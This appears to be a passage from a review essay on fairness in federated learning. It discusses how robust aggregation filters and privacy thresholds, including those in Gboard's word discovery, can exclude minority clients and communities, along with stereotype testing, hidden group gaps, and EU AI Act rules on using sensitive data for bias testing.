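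*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) presents a method that learns how much weight to give each client. In one test on handwritten digits, 10% of clients were malicious. The method caught 70% of them and classified 94% of all clients correctly. These figures imply that, out of every 100 clients, it missed three attackers and wrongly flagged three honest clients. It therefore flagged about 3% of honest clients, but they made up 30% of all the clients it flagged.

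The paper calls such mistakes "less critical in practice" when most clients are honest. This is reasonable if the mistakes are random, since the remaining honest clients hold similar data. But if a small community supplies five of the 90 honest clients and all three wrongly flagged clients are among them, the community loses most of its influence on the model, even though the overall rate of mistakes is the same. *RAB2-DEF* (2024), which proposes another defence, criticises researchers more broadly for concentrating on stopping attacks and neglecting fairness to clients with poor-quality data.

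### Why the server cannot tell the difference

Rance and Svoboda argue that no filter that looks only at updates can solve this. In their simple task, the unusual client taught the model that the answer to its special input was 1. If the developers had defined the right answer as 0, the same update would have been sabotage. A filter that accepts the update in the first case also accepts it in the second, because the update contains no information about which task the developers intended.

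In federated learning, the server has to judge a client by its update, whereas a developer with pooled data who finds a batch of odd records can open them and see whether they are nonsense or a dialect. Developers with pooled data can still throw out minority records by mistake, especially if they clean the data automatically, but they can go back and check the records.

Filters that use more information do better, but they can still reject honest clients. Rance and Svoboda tried rejecting any update that made the model less fair, instead of any that looked odd. Under an attack aimed at fairness, this kept the gap between the favoured data and the rest almost unchanged. But an honest client with rare data can make the model less fair for a few rounds before making it fairer. In another artificial task, the filter rejected such a client, and accuracy on that client's data fell to 75%.

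Wu, Curtis and Robinson (2026), in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, use a small trusted dataset to learn how much weight to give each client while limiting the gap between social groups. Their method is for clients that send processed data to the server once, and it still works when most clients are unreliable. It needs a sample of perhaps 0.5% of each client's data, drawn from the same population, which they acknowledge may not always be feasible.

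Distance-based filters can also let harmful updates through. *Fairis* (2026) points out that an attack on one group can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged and look like an ordinary update. A federation using such a filter could therefore exclude an honest clinic with unusual patients and still accept an update designed to harm those patients.

### Privacy harms and reputational harms

According to Taik and colleagues, privacy harms arise when privacy techniques affect people unequally, for example when noise reduces accuracy more for clients with small or unusual datasets. Reputational harms arise when a defence wrongly flags an honest client as an attacker. The client may be shut out of training, miss rewards and future work, and lose its partners' trust. Citing Touat and Bouchenak (2023), Taik and colleagues call such errors a common risk.

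The first category mixes quality-of-service harms with losses of privacy. If noise makes a keyboard worse for speakers of a dialect, they suffer a quality-of-service harm caused by a privacy technique. If a model leaks more about them than about other people, that is a loss of privacy. The distinction matters because reducing the noise would improve the keyboard but increase the leak.

Reputational harm mostly affects institutions, because a hospital's partners know its name and may remember that the software flagged it. Phones usually contribute anonymously, so a rejected phone has no reputation to lose, but its owner's way of writing is still left out of the model. Aggregating by the median flags no one, but it can leave out a hospital's patients as completely as a rule that expels the hospital.

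### The cost of going without

Removing the protections could hurt minorities more than keeping them does. Models memorise unusual records more easily, so people in small groups have more to lose from weak privacy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) measured this on images with majority and minority subgroups. The test plants a known record in the training data and checks how easily an observer can tell from the model that it was there, which gives an estimate of ε and so of how much the model actually leaks. The estimate was 1.145 for a minority record and 0.043 for a majority one. By the definition above, including the minority record could make some result about 3.1 times as likely, compared with 1.04 times for the majority record.

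The same paper proposes a defence that removes records the model is likely to memorise. The defence removed minority records more often and made the model less accurate for minorities, though the effect was weaker when the groups were closer in size. The paper argues that this is hard to avoid because any method that prevents memorisation has to act on the records most prone to it.

Rance and Svoboda's results similarly support attack filters. They trained a model to predict income from census records split among ten clients, one of which sent updates intended to make the model worse for women. With plain averaging, the gap in accuracy between the data the attacker favoured and the rest grew by 53 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by only three. Krum and the trimmed mean kept the change in the gap below two points.

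The filters also widened the gap between common and uncommon records in this task, but only by about half a point with Krum and two points with the trimmed mean. The researchers also tried capping and light noise as a defence against attackers, which widened that gap by 52 points. On the photographs and the Reddit posts, this defence gave almost no protection against the attack.

These figures support using Krum or the trimmed mean in a federation that expects attackers, but they come from the easiest case for a filter, because the researchers had dealt the census records out evenly and no client was very unusual. The six-client task shows how much harm a filter can do when one client holds data that no other client has. Real federations of hospitals probably fall between these two cases.

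The expected number of attackers also matters. Anyone can install an app, so a federation of phones has good reason to guard against malicious clients. The hospitals in the brain-tumour federation had to pass ethics and security checks before joining, so attackers among them are unlikely. In a federation like that, a rule that always discards the most unusual update will mostly discard honest ones. Taik and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether excluding an honest client would do more damage than missing an attacker.

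When the clients are hospitals rather than phones, the coordinator knows who they are and can also ask them to check their data. When Site 48 scored far below the others, no filter could have determined from its updates whether it had unusual patients or mislabelled scans, but its staff could have found out by checking the scans.

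## Missing words and stereotypes in federated language models

The caps and noise that protect phone users' privacy also affect which words a keyboard can offer them. Leaving out a community's words or names is a form of erasure, and so a representational harm. Representational harms are the least studied of the three types in federated systems. Taik and colleagues give them two sentences in their review, warning that biased data can lead federated systems to reinforce stereotypes or marginalise groups, especially in vision and language applications.

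Google has published a good deal about how it finds missing words, but not about which users' words remain missing. There is even less evidence on stereotypes, and no experiment appears to have compared stereotyping in federated models with stereotyping in models trained on pooled data.

### What a missing word does

A keyboard's language model uses a fixed list of words, called its vocabulary. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* notes that when a word is not on the list, the keyboard cannot suggest it, cannot recognise it when someone types by sliding a finger across the keys, and may change it to another word even when the user typed it correctly. Developers fix the vocabulary before training starts, so this harm begins at model initialisation.

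Leaving typos or spellings like "cooool" out of a keyboard's vocabulary doesn't erase anyone. Erasure is more plausible when the keyboard keeps changing a surname common in one immigrant community into an English word. This is also a quality-of-service harm, because people with that surname have to retype it. Users can usually add words by hand, but Shelby and colleagues count that kind of extra effort as a harm.

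Missing words can also affect large groups. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google worked with the Real Academia Española, the body that oversees the Spanish language, to improve Gboard's dictionary for Spain. The missing words included "cuidáis", "invitáis" and "tiráis", ordinary verb forms that people in Spain use when talking to friends. After Google added the new words and retrained the model, the share of typed words missing from the vocabulary fell by 7.3%, and people typed faster and changed fewer words.

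Taking words from a dictionary raises no privacy problem because it doesn't use anyone's messages. But many languages have no academy to compile one, and academies are slow to list slang. Engineers have to get the remaining words from people's phones, where the words missing from the model's vocabulary also include passwords and card numbers.

### Finding words one letter at a time

In *Federated Heavy Hitters Discovery with Differential Privacy*, Zhu, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that finds words many people type without collecting whole words from anyone. The server builds a tree of word beginnings, called a trie, one letter per round. In their example, 20 people each have one missing word. Four have "sun", four have "moon", three have "star", and the other nine each have a unique word. In each round the server picks ten people at random and keeps any beginning that gets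 at least two votes.

1. The ten people vote for the first letter of their word. The letters "s" and "m" each get at least two votes.
2. The server picks ten people again. Only those whose word starts with "s" or "m" vote, and they give their first two letters. The server keeps "st", "su" and "mo".
3. In the third round the server keeps "sta", "sun" and "moo".
4. In the fourth round, people with "sun" vote that the word ends there, and the server has found it. "Moon" gets enough votes to continue. "Star" drops out, because the server happened to pick fewer than two of the three people who have it.
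5. In the fifth round the server learns that "moon" is complete. The sixth round adds nothing, and the method stops.

Zhu and colleagues proved that selecting people at random and requiring a minimum number of votes is enough for differential privacy, without added noise. A password that only one person types can never get two votes. But the method also lost the word "star" by chance, although 15% of the people used it.

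With real populations the server needs more votes. For 10 million users and ε = 2, Zhu and colleagues give settings under which the server samples about 139,000 users per round and requires 13 votes. Suppose that 500 of the 10 million belong to a community that shares a word. The server samples about 1.4% of users, so a round includes only seven of the 500 on average, and the chance of 13 or more votes in a given round is less than 3%. Other words with the same first letters add votes in the early rounds, but once no other word shares the letters reached so far, all the votes must come from the community in every remaining round.

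Running the method separately for each language does not solve this. The table shows the settings of Zhu and colleagues applied to populations of different sizes, assuming each person has one missing word.

| Users of the keyboard | People asked per round | Votes needed | Users a word needs to average that many votes | As a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 181 | 10 | about 550 | 5.5% |
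| 100,000 | 1,648 | 11 | about 670 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 15,100 | 12 | about 790 | 0.08% |
| 10,000,000 | 139,425 | 13 | about 930 | 0.009% |

The number of people who must share a word for the method to find it changes little with the size of the population. In a language with 10 million users, the method can find words that fewer than one person in 10,000 types, but in a language with 10,000 users, it will usually miss a word unless about one person in 18 types it. A community of 500 is too small in every row of the table. Stronger privacy makes its words even harder to find. At ε = 1, *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics* (2023) sampled 0.79% of users and required ten votes, but only about four of the 500 would vote.

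### Google's search for new Gboard words

*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a modified version that Google later ran on Gboard. For each letter position, the server collects votes from a new group of 500,000 users and keeps the 10,000 word beginnings with the most votes, rather than all those above a fixed minimum. Each phone reports on up to 60 words, roughly one for each day of a 60-day period. The phone also disguises its votes, so that even someone who could see them individually on the server could not be sure what anyone typed.

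The disguise makes rare words hard to detect. With 10,000 beginnings and 100 possible next characters, there are a million options at each position. By the method's formula, a phone reporting one word sends a set of 46 options, which includes the true one only about half the time. The 500,000 phones send 30 million of these sets, so each option appears in about 1,365 of them by chance, give or take about 37. To rank in the top 10,000, an option has to appear about 85 times more than that average, which takes about 170 phones that have the word.

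If the keyboard had 50 million users, the server would ask 1% of them at each position. It would reach about five members of a community of 500, who would add two or three votes to the 1,365. The word would need about 17,000 users to have a 50% chance of surviving one position. Sun and colleagues themselves calculate that a word contributed fewer than 45 times has at most a 5% chance of being released.

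They tuned the method on rare words that Gboard already knew, and the best version found words that made up 92.1% of the use of those rare words. In a run with 15 million US English users, the method found words that made up 16.8% of the use of words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. Sun and Sun report 17.5% for Indonesian.

Much of the remainder is probably typos, phone numbers and one-off spellings that no vocabulary should contain. The words the method found in US English included "dragonborn", "srry", and the Spanish words "quede" and "tiene". Spanish speakers in the United States are numerous enough for a search meant for English to find their words, but speakers of a smaller immigrant language may not be. Sun and colleagues report coverage only for the whole population, so readers cannot tell how it differed between communities.

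Sun and Sun acknowledge that the method is less accurate for languages with fewer users. In 2025 Google announced a replacement, confidential federated analytics, which Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) describe in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. Phones encrypt words missing from their dictionaries and upload them to the same kind of secure hardware that Google's newer training system uses. A program there limits how many words each phone can contribute, counts the words, adds noise to the counts, and releases only words whose noisy counts exceed a threshold.

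Small communities benefit when the program can count every upload and add noise once to each total, instead of having every phone disguise its own votes. Suppose the noise is typically about 10 and the threshold is 100. If 400 of the 500 people in a community upload their word, its total will easily pass the threshold.

According to Van Overveldt and Ramage, the older method took weeks and often failed to find new words in languages with few users, while the new one found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. They say that people type in more than 900 languages on Gboard and that the new method reaches more of them. But they give a count only for Indonesian, one of the two languages that already had enough users for the older method. An improvement for languages with few users is plausible because of how the new method works, but they give no figures for it.

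### Why the threshold stays

A word that 40 people type would still miss the threshold in the example. Google has a good reason to exclude such words, because a word known only to a few people can identify them, and a program cannot reliably tell a rare surname from a password. Publishing every word would therefore harm small communities in a different way, by exposing their members. Lowering the threshold would also help less than it seems to, because the model would still have to learn when to suggest the word from the same few people, under the caps and noise described earlier.

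But the threshold can exclude a community's own words while admitting other people's words about it. If 50,000 people type an insult for a community and 40 members type the community's own name for itself, the list of discovered words will include the insult but not the name. Engineers can remove the insult from the list before it reaches anyone's keyboard, but they would have to learn the missing name from the community itself, as Google learned the Spanish verb forms from an outside body.

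### Testing for stereotypes

Researchers often test language models for stereotypes with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences about historically disadvantaged groups. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) computes the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotype more likely:

score = (100 / N) × Σᵢ 1[log P(stereotypeᵢ) > log P(anti-stereotypeᵢ)]

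N is the number of pairs, P is the probability the model gives a sentence, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model that prefers the stereotype in 62 of 100 pairs scores 62, and one with no overall preference scores 50. An overall score can mislead, since a model that scored 70 on race and 30 on age would also score 50 overall if the test had equal numbers of race and age pairs. The test also covers only the stereotypes its writers thought to include, and it measures the model's preferences, not the effects on readers.

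To test whether federated training changes how much a language model stereotypes, one could train two copies from the same starting point, one on pooled text and the other federatedly on the same text, and run a stereotype test on both. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) fine-tuned language models on financial and medical question sets in three ways: with all the data pooled, with the data split among several institutions in a federation, and with each institution training alone. It compared the models on accuracy, and a stereotype test would have taken little extra work. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses CrowS-Pairs and two similar tests, StereoSet and WinoBias, to study private training but not federated training. *Mitigating Group-Level Fairness Disparities in Federated Visual Language Models* (2025) addresses gaps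 between demographic groups, not stereotyping, in models that combine images and text.

None of the six federated benchmarks that Oh and Bui (2026) examined in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* measures bias directly, though three cover it partially. Three of the six centralised benchmarks they examined measure it directly. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

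Oh and Bui attribute the gap to privacy, because the server cannot see the clients' data or what their models produce. This is convincing for personalised models that stay on people's phones, but less so for a single shared model. CrowS-Pairs needs only the model, which the server has, so a developer could run it after every round without learning anything about a client. Privacy therefore does not explain why nobody seems to have published the comparison.

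### What clients inherit

Without that comparison, the best guide to stereotypes in a federated model is the model it started from. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* explains that Gboard's engineers first train a language model on web text, then on users' data with differential privacy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* introduced this for Gboard in 2023, because a model already trained on web text has less to learn from the noisy updates. Taik and colleagues warn that the starting model introduces bias if its training text does not resemble the clients' data.

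The noise added in private training obscures rare patterns more than common ones, so users' data will mostly correct the starting model on subjects that many people write about. What the model has learned about a small group probably still comes largely from the web, where other people may have written much of the text about that group. This is an inference from how private training works, and nobody seems to have measured it in a keyboard model.

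Larger models may change even less. Oh and Bui describe a common arrangement in which clients leave the pretrained model frozen and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the client uses

W + BA

and trains only the two thin tables B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With B and A each eight numbers wide, they hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. Every client starts with the same W, and so with the same stereotypes. An adapter can counteract them, but only if the clients' text gives it a reason to. If the text is about invoices, whatever W encodes about women or Muslims is likely to remain, and that would be equally true with pooled data.

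One objection is that small adapters can have large effects. Oh and Bui cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety training. Developers train many models to avoid stereotypes, and the clients' training might undo some of that. Oh and Bui also argue that small losses could build up from round to round. If a model initially follows a rule against demeaning language 95% of the time, and each round lowers that rate by a tenth of a percentage point, it will follow the rule 85% of the time after 100 rounds. Their argument is theoretical, and they measured no such decline, but it is a reason to test the model during training as well as at the end.

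Keyboard models are much smaller than these. By 2026, the largest that Daly and colleagues had trained in Google's newer system had 10 million parameters. Such a model mostly suggests the next word, so a stereotype would show up in small ways, such as offering "he" after "the surgeon said" and "she" after "the nurse said". A single suggestion does little harm, but the harm could add up over the many suggestions a keyboard makes.

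### Reading, filtering and tracing

If a test found a stereotype, a developer with pooled text could look for its cause in ways that a federated developer could not.

| Task | Pooled text | Text that stays on phones | Encrypted uploads to secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the examples | Possible | Not possible | Not possible |
| Remove harmful examples | By hand or with a program | Only with a program that runs on the phones | Only with a program approved before the upload |
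| Trace an output to its source | Search the text for similar passages | Not possible from the server | Not possible by hand, and no program can do it once the keys expire |

The limits on reading users' text matter most. Whether a sentence demeans a group often depends on who wrote it and to whom, and members of a group may use a word among themselves that is an insult from anyone else. A filter that removes every message containing the word would also remove the group's own conversations, and so add the harm of erasure. A developer with pooled text can read a sample of what the filter removed and correct the filter, but nobody can do this when the text stays on users' phones.

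Google is working on partial substitutes. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that lets developers learn how people use AI features on their phones, and where those features fail, without seeing the data. A 2026 talk published by USENIX, a computing association, explains that the system uses a language model inside the secure hardware to read each transcript and sort it into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. Analysts can give the model any instruction, but they receive only noisy counts for categories that are common enough to release.

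A developer could use the same design to measure how many messages stereotype a given group. However, the language model classifying the messages may have learned the same stereotypes, and the developer could not read the messages to check its classifications. The threshold would also hide the count for a very small group.

Daly and colleagues also mention using the hardware to generate artificial text that resembles the users' own, which engineers could read freely. But as with the artificial records discussed earlier, privacy noise may make the text least accurate for the smallest groups.

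Tracing is hard for a more basic reason. Differential privacy keeps each person's influence small, so there is usually no single source to find. One person typing abuse all day can therefore hardly affect the model, but stereotypes that many people share can still get through because they come from many phones. Tracing is also difficult with pooled text, since a large model's output rarely comes from one passage. Still, a developer with pooled text can at least find the passages that resemble the output and retrain without them. A federated developer who finds a stereotype can block the output, as Google did with its photo labels, or go back to the starting model, which was trained on web text that engineers can read.

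## What fairness tests hide

Suppose ten clients have 1,000 users each, and 95% of each client's users belong to the majority. At every client, the shared model is right for 94% of majority users and 70% of minority users. Accuracy is then 92.8% at every client, so the accuracy gap between clients is zero while the gap between groups is 24 percentage points.

Of each client's 72 errors, 57 are among its 950 majority users and 15 are among its 50 minority users. If the model served the minority as well as the majority, a minority user's chance of an error would fall from 30% to 6%, but an engineer watching average accuracy would see it rise only from 92.8% to 94%.

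The harm from such errors depends on the product. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) gives the example of a smart speaker that wrongly detects its wake word more often in one group's speech. The speaker would send more of that group's unrelated conversation to the company's servers, so the group would be surveilled more as well as served worse.

### Tests that reach only some clients

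Most federated developers have no representative test set of their own. In *Federated Fairness Analytics*, Dilley, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues (2024) describe the usual substitute, federated evaluation. Each client holds out some of its own examples, tests the model on them and reports the result. Dilley and colleagues note that servers typically collect only basic measures, which in practice often means one accuracy figure per client.

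Some researchers apply Jain's index to these figures, and others apply it to the number of turns each client gets. In the opening example, the index would be a perfect 1. Dilley and colleagues' toolkit also compares error rates between social groups, but it assumes that clients and server already know which groups to protect and how to identify them, which is usually not the case on phones.

Taik and colleagues use the term evaluation bias for tests whose data or conditions do not match the setting where people will use the model. One cause in federated learning is that the clients that test the model are often the same ones that trained it. In the earlier example of a keyboard with 700 new phones and 300 old ones, a typical round included 280 new phones and 15 old ones. If the model is right 90% of the time on new phones and 70% on old ones, a test on that round's phones gives an accuracy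 of 89%, but the accuracy for all 1,000 users is 84%.

### What 121 papers tested

Taik and colleagues searched DBLP, an index of computer-science publications, for papers up to December 2024 that combined "federated learning" with "fair" or "bias". They included work from networking and economics, and removed theses, duplicates, paywalled papers they could not access, and papers that used "bias" in its statistical sense. They recorded each paper's definition of fairness, its motivating example, the stage its remedy changed and the data it used.

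About a third of the 121 papers adapted group fairness from ordinary machine learning, and 28% aimed for even performance across clients. Another 26 papers (about 21%) were on collaborative fairness, and about 8% were on who gets to take part. The rest were surveys and other work.

Most remedies change the middle stages of the process. Papers on participation mostly change client selection or let the server accept late updates. Papers on group fairness usually adjust local training and then reweight the updates at aggregation, and only one of them changed client selection. Papers on even performance cover more stages, but few papers of any kind deal with problem formulation, model initialisation or evaluation. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness went wrong at problem formulation, so a better way of averaging updates would not have helped its patients.

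Fewer than 10% of the papers used data from the field they discussed. Papers on group fairness often cite finance, justice and healthcare, then divide a standard dataset of incomes, criminal records or celebrity photographs among invented clients. Only one, on predicting students' results, both started from a real federated problem and tested on real federated data. Of the 26 collaborative papers, one used data relevant to its stated application.

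The categories overlap, and Taik and colleagues acknowledge that sorting papers by hand involves judgement. They also excluded federations whose members hold different information about the same people. The count does not include the 2025 and 2026 methods described earlier, so practice may have improved since.

### Five pitfalls and some replies

Taik and colleagues draw five criticisms from the survey. The first is that papers define fairness between a server and its clients without identifying who could be hurt. There is a good defence of q-FFL on this point, since a general algorithm is supposed to work for many kinds of client, and Li and colleagues, who proposed it, were open that devices may not divide along social lines. That defence doesn't cover a paper that opens with a story about minority patients and then reports only the variance across clients.

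Taik and colleagues also object to synthetic clients, where a rare digit stands in for a disadvantaged community, though they accept that such clients are useful for testing prototypes. Researchers use them because real federated data are private by design, so nobody else could repeat an experiment on them. A test on handwritten digits can show that an algorithm does what its equations predict, but not whether it would improve the treatment of patients or borrowers. Better data exist, including the US census records and the FLamby hospital datasets, though Taik and colleagues consider both limited in scope.

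The third complaint is that schemes that reward members according to their contribution protect the system from free-riders rather than protecting the people it serves. Defenders of these schemes can reply that large members might otherwise leave.

The fourth pitfall is changing only one stage to remedy unfairness. A late correction cannot supply what a model never learned because some phones could not enrol, though it can sometimes undo an early bias. Chang and Shokri, for example, removed about three-quarters of one gap by shrinking 104 weights in a finished model. Changing one thing at a time also lets researchers find out what caused an improvement.

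The last criticism is that papers pick one definition of fairness when several matter at once. Taik and colleagues imagine banks that share a fraud detector. The banks want it to work equally well for each of them, their customers need it to work equally well for each social group, and paying banks by contribution could penalise one that serves minorities. These aims can conflict, so researchers have to choose what to optimise, but reporting the other measures takes little extra work, and few of the papers did so.

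### Federations that correct the wrong gap

A federation that tests for gaps between groups can still mislead its members if it reports only the average gap. Suppose that 20 banks agree to reduce the gap between men and women. At ten of them the gap falls from 0.18 to 0.06, and at the other ten it rises from 0.02 to 0.04. The average gap halves, from 0.10 to 0.05, even though the gap has doubled at half the banks.

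Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, tested whether something like this happens. They used 20 of the 51 parties in the US census data, with at most 20,000 training records each, and predicted income in one experiment and employment in another. They deleted records so that the data was biased mainly by sex for ten parties and mainly by marital status for the other ten. The models did not receive sex, marital status or race as inputs.

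Three federated methods then tried to narrow one of the two gaps:

- FedMinMax gives more weight to whichever demographic group the model serves worst. It is the same idea as agnostic federated learning, applied to groups of people instead of clients.
- PUFFLE has each client train against both its errors and its demographic-parity gap. A setting, λ, fixes the balance between them. Near 0 only accuracy counts, and near 1 the model becomes fair by guessing.
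- Reweighting is the correction that Chang and Shokri tested, which each client applies to its own records.

Each party also trained two models alone, an ordinary one and one corrected for the wider of its own gaps. The corrected model is the important comparison, because a party that cares about fairness can correct its own model without joining a federation.

Compared with training an ordinary local model, joining a federation helped parties whose bias matched the one it corrected for. Parties with data biased by sex consistently had a smaller sex gap after joining. When the federation corrected for the other attribute, the gap that mattered to a party was often larger than if the party had trained alone with no fairness correction.

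The federations looked weaker when compared with the corrected local models. Only a minority of parties had a smaller gap after joining, though more gained accuracy. On income, Vermont had a smaller sex gap in a federation than with its own corrected model in all five comparisons that Corbucci and colleagues list, and West Virginia did in four. Vermont, Wyoming and South Dakota were among the states that gained repeatedly. They may have had the most to learn from others because their small populations give them few records, but the more populous Utah gained too, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

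Joining a federation that shared its aim did not always narrow a party's gaps the most. In five of the six comparisons on each dataset, correcting for marital status narrowed gaps more than correcting for sex did, sometimes even for parties whose main problem was the gap between sexes. Corbucci and colleagues suspect that these parties also had sizeable marital-status gaps, so that reducing those helped reduce the gap between sexes.

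They also tried splitting the federation in two, with a separate model for each aim. On income, this narrowed both gaps for both clusters, with a slight loss of accuracy. On employment, it helped the cluster that corrected for sex but not the one that corrected for marital status. To form such clusters, members have to know how their data are biased and disclose this, but many joined a federation to avoid sharing that kind of information.

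The experiment has limits. The researchers made the biases stronger than they were in the real data, and many of the gaps were small, so some gains and losses may not matter. A party with 20,000 records can also train a good model alone, unlike a hospital with four cases. Still, the researchers' advice to compare the federation's model with a corrected local one is sound for any member with enough data to train one.

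### Measuring group gaps without seeing the data

Institutions that know their users' groups can find the gap in error rates between groups from totals alone, as in the earlier example of two banks. In the opening example, secure aggregation would give the coordinator 570 errors among 9,500 majority users and 150 among 500 minority users, so the error rates are 6% and 30%, a gap of 24 points.

Adding up the clients' results also makes the measurement more reliable. A single client's estimate of the model's accuracy for its 50 minority users would typically be off by about 6.5 points through chance alone. With all 500 users, the typical error is about 2 points.

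Secure sums can reveal private data when numbers are small. With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own counts from the total to get the other's. If a group has one member, the total reveals whether the model was wrong about that person. Coordinators can withhold small totals or add noise to them, but either step hides the model's errors on the smallest groups.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* adds cryptography that can prove a fairness gap was calculated correctly, but not that it was the right gap to calculate. In its healthcare test, a model predicted deaths in intensive care across 30 simulated hospitals, all built from the database of a single medical centre in Boston. The demographic-parity gap fell from 0.248 to 0.031, below the target of 0.05. But demographic parity is a strange target for predicting deaths, since a perfectly accurate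 model would miss it if one group of patients were older and sicker.

Phones are harder, because the owner's group is itself private and the operator may not be trusted with it. Juarez and Korolova designed a method in which each phone scrambles its answer before sending it. With probabilities of 0.8, chosen here for illustration, one version works like this:

1. The phone calculates the model's accuracy for its owner, say 0.70.
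2. It reports the owner's true group with probability 0.8. Otherwise it reports the other group and replaces the accuracy with 0, so that it does not distort that group's average.
3. It turns the accuracy into +1 or −1 at random. For 0.70, it picks +1 with probability 0.85, because the average of many such picks is 0.70.
4. It flips the sign with probability 0.2.

On average, a minority phone adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.70, or 0.336, to its group's total. The server divides the total by 0.48 times the number of people in the group to recover 0.70. It needs a rough estimate of the group's size, for instance from a survey. Because scrambling could have produced any single report, owners who fear disclosure have less reason to lie about their group.

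The protection is a form of differential privacy that each phone applies for itself. A minority phone with perfect accuracy reports "minority, +1" 64% of the time, and a majority phone does so 10% of the time. The ratio is 6.4, so ε is about 1.86. Juarez and Korolova's formula gives 1.39, but their proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. The same error affects their main result for this version, which is that 10 million phones in two equal groups are enough to measure a gap to within one percentage point at an ε of 1.86. The correct ε is about 2.4, which gives somewhat weaker privacy but does not make the method impractical.

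They also found that the error grows quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of phones. The table gives the typical error in a group's measured accuracy for the settings above, calculated with their variance formula.

| Group's share of phones | 1 million phones | 10 million phones | 100 million phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 points | 0.09 points | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 2.0 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
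| 1% | 9.5 points | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.1% | 93 points | 30 points | 9 points |

Among a million phones with a 1% minority, 8,000 members report their group truthfully, and 198,000 non-members falsely claim to belong to it. The false reports cancel out on average, but they add a lot of random variation. A gap of 24 points would be easy to detect for a group of 5%, but undetectable for a group of 0.1% unless about 100 million phones answered.

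Google's secure hardware, which adds noise only once to each total, could measure a group's accuracy much more precisely. Noise of about 10 would cause an error of about one percentage point for a group of 1,000 people, but 25 points for a group of 40. In every design, accuracy is hardest to measure for the groups most likely to be missing from training.

### What EU law allows and requires

All these methods require knowing which group each person belongs to. European data-protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data and restricts their use. Sex and age are not on the list, so testing for a gap between men and women is legally simpler.

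The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to let more organisations use special-category data to look for bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the regulation enters into force.

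An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must secure the sensitive data, document who has access, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data-protection authorities had asked in January for testing with such data to remain limited to what is strictly necessary. The final text kept that wording.

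The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the extended permission does not oblige anyone to test for bias. Only providers of high-risk systems must look for bias and correct it, and the amendment postponed that obligation to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's list leaves out fraud detection, so a federation of banks like the one described earlier could test for bias but would not have to.

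It is less clear who in a federation would bear the duty. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a definition of a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Applying this definition to federations requires inference. A company that trains a keyboard model on its users' phones is clearly the provider, but a keyboard is not normally a high-risk system.

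In a hospital federation, a coordinator that releases the model under its own name would probably be the provider, and the hospitals would be deployers. The coordinator would then be required to test the model but have no patient records, and the hospitals that hold the records would only be permitted to test it. If there is no coordinator and each hospital puts the model into service under its own name, every hospital might count as a provider, even one with four cases.

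The Act may offer a way to connect the two. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies its components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. It is uncertain whether a hospital that sends updates counts as a supplier, but if it does, the agreement could also require it to send error counts by ethnicity. Counting inside each hospital and sharing only secure totals would also fit the condition that no other party may have access to the sensitive data. Scrambled reports from phones fit it less clearly, because each report carries some information about the phone owner's group, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether that counts as passing on sensitive data.
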